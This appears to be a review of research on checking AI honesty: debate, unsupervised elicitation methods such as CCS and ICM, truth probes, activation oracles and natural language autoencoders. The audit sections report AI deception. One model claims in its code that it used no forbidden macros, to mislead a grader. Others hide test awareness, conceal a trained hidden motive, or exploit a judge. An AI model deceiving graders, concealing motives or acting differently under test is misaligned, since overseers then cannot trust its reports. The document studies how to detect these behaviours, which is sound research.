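| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
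| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still clear. Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers, and it seldom made them more likely to reject right ones. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect on the programming problems, so the benefit came from the criticism and not just from the extra computation.

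In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less often once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that the more capable pairings may have done better for other reasons.

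When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers. One would expect this if a critic shares the misconceptions of the model it criticises, which is likely when both are copies of the same model.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals changed few verdicts and did not improve the scores. This is useful for anyone who wants a quick check, but it gives little support to the theory behind debate, which relies on narrowing the disagreement over many rounds. Rebuttals might still matter in training, or on questions where the first criticism is harder to assess.

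### Human judges and model judges

Later in the year, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The human participants made 507 judgements. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

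The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, so more than four in ten still chose the false one. Those who were very confident did better. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, which makes the contrast between the two methods less clear. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

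The results for model judges varied. When they received no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall may be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about what it would have scored by guessing.

One reason for the difference is that the leading models already knew most of the answers, while the people had much more to learn. Debate could correct few of the models' mistakes but could make them doubt many right answers. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with a false one.

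This may be because post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model told to hold a belief may look through the debate for ways to defend it, while most people have little attachment to a vague impression about aircraft. But this explanation is incomplete, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs in the same way, improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Models in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues also often abandoned a false fact in their instructions when challenged. Another possible reason, suggested by the judges that stopped checking in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, is that some weaker models defer to a fluent argument instead of testing it.

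Adding more model judges didn't solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority often gave way, and in panels of identical models they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion. Variety among the judges seems to matter more than their number, as with shared errors between a supervisor and the model it checks.

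### Whether lying is harder for the debaters

In these experiments, a debater assigned the false side may sincerely believe it, in which case it isn't lying and may argue as well as an honest opponent. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contentious issues, putting each question five times and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's opinion was stable. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

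The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the claim that lying is harder. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The second debater also had a significant advantage when it could see the first one's latest argument before replying.

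The models' persuasive advantage came from believing what they argued, and these questions had no agreed right answers. On a factual question, a model that sincerely held a misconception might have the same advantage, so debate would reward honesty without ensuring that the true answer won. The models also did not reliably choose honesty. When the researchers described the judge as a person with opposing views and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

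Debate is meant to be a training method, but all of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite two recent studies that did train models to debate. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. In Wells and colleagues (2026), training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

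## The view that a model's own consistency reveals what it takes to be true

Debate needs a judge, and other researchers want to do without one. They reason that a model learns to distinguish true statements from false ones during pretraining, because the distinction helps it predict text. If so, a developer only has to find the distinction inside the model, not teach it with labelled examples. A method that uses no human labels also can't copy labellers' mistakes.

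The search relies on truth following logical rules. The owner of a large program may be unable to tell whether a function contains a security hole, but knows that "it does" and "it doesn't" can't both be right. Most other things a model represents, such as the topic or style of a text, have no reason to follow this rule. Researchers can therefore look for something in the model that follows it, and hope that they have found the model's representation of truth.

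### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Like other truth-detection methods, CCS trains a probe on a model's activations, but it does so without labels for which statements are true.

The researcher collects yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". One text in each pair is true, though the researcher needn't know which. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the end of each.

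The two sets of activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Most of the remaining difference within a pair should then come from one text being true and the other false.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions:

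loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the second measures confidence. Without the confidence term, a probe could give every text a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless, and without the consistency term it could give every text a probability of 0.

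| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the result is 0.85, so the answer is "yes". But a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, as the first and last rows show, so the method sorts the texts into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose which group to call true by reporting whichever option gave the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the right answers. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

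"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news stories and common sense. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 percent. These averages leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the question sets. The models are long out of date, but the result surprised people because it was not obvious that a probe trained without labels could beat guessing.

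In another test, which bears more directly on honesty, they put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to imitate the errors. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS scored 82.1 percent on the same model before the change and 83.8 percent after it, so the probe seemed to find knowledge that the model's answers no longer reflected. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, which suggests that the unusual prompt may have confused it. The accuracy of CCS also fell, from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, when it used activations from the part of the network that produces the output. Burns and colleagues had no way at the time to test CCS on a model that was trying to deceive.

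Despite its name, CCS relies more on confidence than on consistency. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term in turn on five datasets where the full method's accuracy was between 87 and 100 percent. Accuracy was still between 81 and 100 percent without the consistency term, but fell to between 60 and 70 percent without the confidence term. Blocking the useless 0.5 solution in other ways didn't restore the accuracy.

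Their explanation is that activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the probe picks a direction with little variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so the pairs are consistent whatever the texts say. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation. Truth is often one of these, because the texts in each pair differ in little else. When truth is less prominent, the result can depend on the probe's random starting weights. On one dataset, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent over 30 starts. On another, the most consistent direction tracked whether an event was pleasant rather than whether the answer was right.

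### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of statements as true or false so that the labels fit together as well as possible. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

To measure how well the labels fit together, ICM hides one of them, puts all the other labelled statements in the prompt, and checks the probability the pretrained model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and sums the log probabilities to get the set's "mutual predictability". If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, each one is easy to predict from the rest.

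Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions. The rules are simple. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. The score for a labelled set D is:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability and I(D) is the number of contradictions. The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

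Wen and colleagues use four statements as an example. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. The probabilities below are invented to show how the score works. Each contradictory pair counts twice because the formula includes it in both orders.

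| Labels for the four statements | Probability of each label | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labels score much higher than the mixed ones, but labelling everything true scores higher still, because the penalty is small compared with the first term. Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice. Maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

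The search is necessary because even 1,000 statements have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels. It begins with about eight random labels. Starting with none gives the model too little context to understand the task, while labelling everything at random tends to trap the search in a bad solution. ICM then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a statement, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given all the others.
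2. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries each consistent way of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
3. It accepts the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has fallen, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.

The search occasionally accepts a lower score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels. It can also correct early mistakes by revisiting statements. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

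They also tested the method without the rules against contradictions. On TruthfulQA, the questions about popular misconceptions, accuracy fell only a little. On Alpaca, a set of paired responses to users' requests, the search almost always gave every statement the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's accuracy, and that the rules mainly prevent this outcome.

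### Comparing ICM with human labels

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with several other sources of labels, using Meta's pretrained Llama models. The models had to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), correct answers in TruthfulQA, and the more helpful and harmless of two responses in Alpaca.

| Task | CCS | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | Fine-tuned on the dataset's labels |
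|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, the dataset's labels are the correct answers, and ICM came within about a percentage point of them. On Alpaca, each training label is one person's opinion, while the answer key is the majority opinion of four people. ICM predicted the majority opinion better than training on individual opinions did, but that result doesn't test whether ICM can go beyond human judgement.

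The TruthfulQA result, which looks like the best evidence that ICM can avoid human misconceptions, is flawed. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) found that the consistency rule for this task used the answer key. The rule required answers to a question to have the same label whenever the key gave them the same label. For example, London and Rome are both wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. If the model recognises that London is wrong, the rule forces it to mark Rome wrong too, even if it would otherwise have been unsure.

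To test ICM on a task that models do much better than people, Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five people averaged 60 percent, while ICM scored 80 percent, the same as training on the correct labels. ICM had drawn out an ability that the human supervisors lacked, which is what developers of a very capable model would hope for. But when Shrivastava and colleagues asked the same model directly, without ICM, it was already right about 75 percent of the time, so most of its advantage over people didn't depend on ICM. The original study had reported about 65 percent for direct questions, and Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from the prompts, since the original ones ended in a stray space that made the model likely to answer with a number.

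One control gives some support to the idea that ICM finds the model's own concept of the task. Wen and colleagues took the correct labels and changed some at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on these altered labels did substantially worse than those trained on ICM's. ICM's mistakes seem to fit the model's concept of the task, so they interfere less with training. This also means that if the concept is slightly wrong, ICM will probably reproduce the error.

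The method fails when the model has no such concept. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. No method could have inferred this preference from the poems alone. The same limit would apply to a developer's standard of good behaviour if it differed from the standards most prominent in the model.

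### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025. The original search requires all the labelled examples to fit into a single prompt, and these examples were too long for that. They therefore split the data into parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part.

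The data were 5,000 pairs of responses, each labelled to show which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained one reward model on ICM's labels and another on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant on a mixture of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks.

A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants equally good on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, perhaps because human labels are more reliable where an answer is clearly right or wrong. That assistant also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on the chat questions.

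This is a much more realistic test than sorting poems or blog posts, but the scores measure another model's approval, and that model may make some of the same mistakes as the one trained with ICM. Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves on a benchmark of paired answers, where the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two of the hardest parts, where most reward models did little better than guessing, it reached 66 percent. Training on 5,000 ICM labels gave better results than training on 512 human labels, so ICM had the advantage when human labels were scarce.

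People still have to write the description of what the labels mean, in this case "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues say that people must also check whether the model interprets it as intended.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Much of ICM's success doesn't depend on its search. Shrivastava and colleagues tried a method called bootstrapping, which takes less compute. They asked a pretrained model to label some examples directly, put eight of those labelled examples into a prompt, and had the model label a fresh batch. They then used labels from that batch as examples in a longer prompt. Whenever two labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was more confident about.

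This simple procedure closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap between asking a model directly and showing it correctly labelled examples. Even examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so they can only have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced. That supports the view that the model already had the knowledge, but it also means these tasks are too easy to show whether ICM's search adds anything.

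Bootstrapping is also much faster. ICM recalculates the probabilities of all the existing labels each time it considers a new one, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. On the same four chips, ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a large Llama model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's results, as did other researchers they spoke to. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search finished. A researcher with the right answers could have stopped the search before the drop, but the method is meant for people who don't have those answers.

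Another limit appeared with larger datasets. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points. Models trained on their own labels mostly didn't improve, and the accuracy of some fell almost to that of guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues think that this much training with correct labels teaches a model something new, whereas consistency can only draw on what it has already learned.

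### Why consistency might lead to truth

If nobody supplies the right answers, it is puzzling that a model can become more accurate at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the information comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

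The order of the answers makes no difference for an ideal reasoner, and Qiu and colleagues assume this is roughly true of language models. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, except that the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

They illustrate coherence with an example about sauces. Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining probability is split equally among the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries, at 17.5 percent each. For burgers alone, mustard (35 percent) is more probable than mayonnaise (30 percent). But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

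The same arithmetic applies to factual questions. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the model assigns it at least as high a probability as any alternative. By that standard, the most coherent set of answers may include some that are not honest, because the model would have answered differently if asked each question separately.

Qiu and colleagues find coherent sets with Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that repeatedly picks one question and redraws its answer given all the others. They describe debate as the special case with only two "questions", the arguments for and against a claim, where each side keeps rewriting its argument in response to the other. This version leaves out the judge's verdict, which is supposed to reward honesty in the debates Irving and colleagues proposed.

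The theory connects coherence with regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated solutions so that a learner doesn't merely memorise its examples. Without its minus sign, the coherence of a set of answers is approximately the number of bits needed to write the set down in the most efficient code based on the model's predictions. Call this number L. If N of the questions, chosen at random, have correct labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

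difference between accuracy on all questions and on the labelled ones ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 labels and δ set to 0.01, the difference is at most about 16 percentage points if the answers take 20 bits to write down, and about 32 points if they take 100. So a developer has reason to prefer answers that agree with the labels and are highly coherent.

In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is higher when coherence is measured with a model whose predictions are closer to the process that generated the data. They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it has learned from the largest available sample.

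The guarantee covers only very unlucky cases, so the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not be the most accurate in ordinary use. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not compared coherence with other forms of regularisation in experiments. The theorem also assumes that the developer has some correct labels, while ICM and CCS use none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone would give nearly the same result with a suitable number of unlabelled questions, but they offer only an informal argument.

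An early experiment gives some evidence that coherence can expose deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult maths problems, as well as wrong solutions meant to convince. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged solutions one at a time. The researchers also took groups of about five related solutions and measured how much more probable the model rated them together than separately. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. A false argument may look plausible alone but fit badly with other work on the same topic. However, GPT-5 wrote these falsehoods on request and had not been trained to make them fit together.

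Too much pressure towards coherence can also do harm. In another experiment, a small model answered 100 maths problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 percent. As with ICM's collapse on Alpaca, someone would need the right answers to know when to stop. The text also sometimes became unnatural after many rounds.

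One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly consistent. Qiu and colleagues reply that it would conflict with most of what the model learned in pretraining, and so would have low coherence overall. This reply is convincing for fringe beliefs, but less so for mistakes that nearly everyone shares. In their theorem, an answer counts as accurate if it matches what the data-generating process would produce, and for a language model that process includes people writing down their misconceptions, so human mistakes can get in even without human labels.

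Consistency also can't easily reveal what people have overlooked. In 2026, an Anthropic model found a flaw in FFmpeg's video code. Because human reviewers had missed it, the evidence for it was in the code itself. Consistency could have exposed the flaw only if the model had worked out what the code did and connected this with whether it was safe. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to draw superhuman knowledge out of very capable models, partly because some consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues later ran stress tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and found that no existing method worked reliably when something other than truth was more prominent in the data.

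## The view that honesty must be checked in the model's activations

Training rewards a model for its answers, so an answer may reflect what has earned rewards before rather than what the model has worked out. But a model can't deliberately leave a security hole out of its report without representing the hole somewhere in its activations. Researchers who distrust outputs therefore want to check a model's honesty by reading its activations.

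An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, shows why this might work. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to use the answer for harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. The researchers traced the drop to features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts. Features for harm and refusal combined to turn the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that the model still had the information to answer nearly every question, which nobody could have learned from its answers.

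### Supervised truth probes

The simplest tool is a probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. (Contrast-consistent search trains a similar probe without the labels.) A network processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations, and the probe reads those of one layer, either at the last word or averaged over several words. It then computes a probability:

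p(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. If s is 2, the probability is 0.88, and if s is −2, it is 0.12. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimise the average of −log p(true) over the true statements and −log(1 − p(true)) over the false ones. It usually also penalises large weights so that the probe doesn't memorise its examples.

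A probe takes almost no computation, so a developer can run one on everything a model writes. But training one requires correct labels, so developers have to use questions that people can check and hope the probe generalises to harder ones. A probe can also learn to detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to keep a secret word, then trained probes to identify the word from the models' activations. The probes were almost always right, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the word. However, the researchers had trained and tested them on activations from the same models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word.

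A probe also detects only what it was built to detect, and an auditor may not know what to look for. Other tools search more widely. A sparse autoencoder breaks each set of activations into a few features from a long learned list, and a person or a model then names each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in *Circuits Updates*. The output of these tools still needs interpretation, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations in sentences.

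### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it would examine. The oracle's prompt contains an ordinary question and a row of placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers add one vector (a list of activations) from the other model to the oracle's own activations, just after its second layer:

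new vector = h + |h| × (v ÷ |v|)

Here h is the oracle's own vector, v is the vector from the other model, and the bars stand for length. The formula gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

| Task | Where the activations come from | What the oracle has to do |
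|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | Conversations in which the assistant has been told to adopt a personality or keep to a rule | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | Reviews, factual statements and other short texts | Answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | Short stretches of ordinary text or conversation | Predict up to 20 tokens before or after the stretch |

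The third task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. None of the tasks involves a model fine-tuned to keep a secret, so the tests that followed were fairly demanding.

In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions in its prompt and hid this from the user. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracles activations from prompts containing only a person's name. For the three open models, the oracles answered about 14 percent of questions about that person correctly, up from about 5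 percent before oracle training. The prompts did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have been doing more than recovering the prompt text.

Despite these gains, the oracle is still unreliable: it is wrong about the secret word four times out of five. It also isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer when it has little evidence. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, researchers did better without examining activations. They wrote the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it.

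### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

Someone who suspects a model of hiding something might reasonably train an oracle on that model's own activations, expecting the oracle to become better at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this with an eight-billion-parameter model and five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They trained one oracle on the original model, which had no secret, and others on versions that each had a secret word. All the oracles learned from the same questions and differed only in which model supplied the activations.

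| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word | Named the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These results are for models fine-tuned only on the word game and willing to give hints. Every oracle did worse with models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences were smaller.

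The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite. A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the missing word far more often than chance, so the information was still there. Undoing the effects of fine-tuning in a few of the oracle's middle layers partly restored the answer. A likely explanation is that the secret was present in the activations throughout training but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

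The experiment covers one small model and a word game, so it doesn't establish how common such blind spots are. But it gives auditors a reason to test an oracle on known secrets before trusting a report that it found none.

### Natural language autoencoders

The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may simply guess yes. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this by describing activations without a question. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built an NLA at Anthropic whose input is an activation vector and whose code is a passage of English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

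An NLA consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with the vector inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five short descriptions of it. The reconstructor reads only these descriptions and produces a vector. It is a shortened copy of the original network, ending at the layer that the activations came from, with a learned transformation of the output. Training tries to make the new vector as close as possible to the old one:

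reconstruction loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction loss ÷ average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstructed one, and h̄ is the average of all the original vectors. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 0.70 of the variance. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect.

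Plain copies of the model can't do this at first. The verbaliser has never received a vector from a later layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both parts some initial training. They cut texts off at random points and record the activations at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 describes the features of each text that a language model would most need for predicting what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. At this stage the NLA typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

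Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helps keep the English readable, since gibberish that the reconstructor could decode would give just as low a loss. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

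Since no one rates the explanations, the verbaliser can't earn reward by telling evaluators what they want to hear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the original model would not. When entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 competition proposed a similar reward, the Center objected that a reporter could pass on the information in code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to have been in the ordinary meaning of the words.

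### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user's message gave an obvious reason for it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a user message translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

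In another case, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, which made its report misleading. According to the explanations, Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. The explanations referred to deception only when Claude wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, gave further evidence that Claude had calculated 491 before using the tool.

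An audit of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, found behavior closer to lying. The model's instructions prohibited macros (shortcuts for repeated code), but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The audit of Opus 4.6 also looked for cases where the model recognised a safety test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test. More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and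 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share for training, the rate was below 1 percent.

Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried changing how likely it was to believe this. Pushing its activations towards a pattern associated with testing raised the measure, and pushing them away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they rewrote. The percentages are still useful only for comparisons. On one test, the measure indicated less awareness than Claude had expressed in words, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant part of a long response.

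### Finding a hidden motive

The audits of Claude had no known correct answer to check against, but an audit of a model organism does. Researchers had earlier given a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive by training it on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of the reward models used in RLHF, such as for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to find the reason for the model's odd behaviour.

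With an NLA, the auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, even without access to the training data that had created it. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found explanations that linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models.

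The test was easier in one respect than a real investigation would be, because earlier research had shown which layer of this model contained the relevant feature, and the researchers trained the NLA there. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but never the reward models behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train NLAs at several layers.

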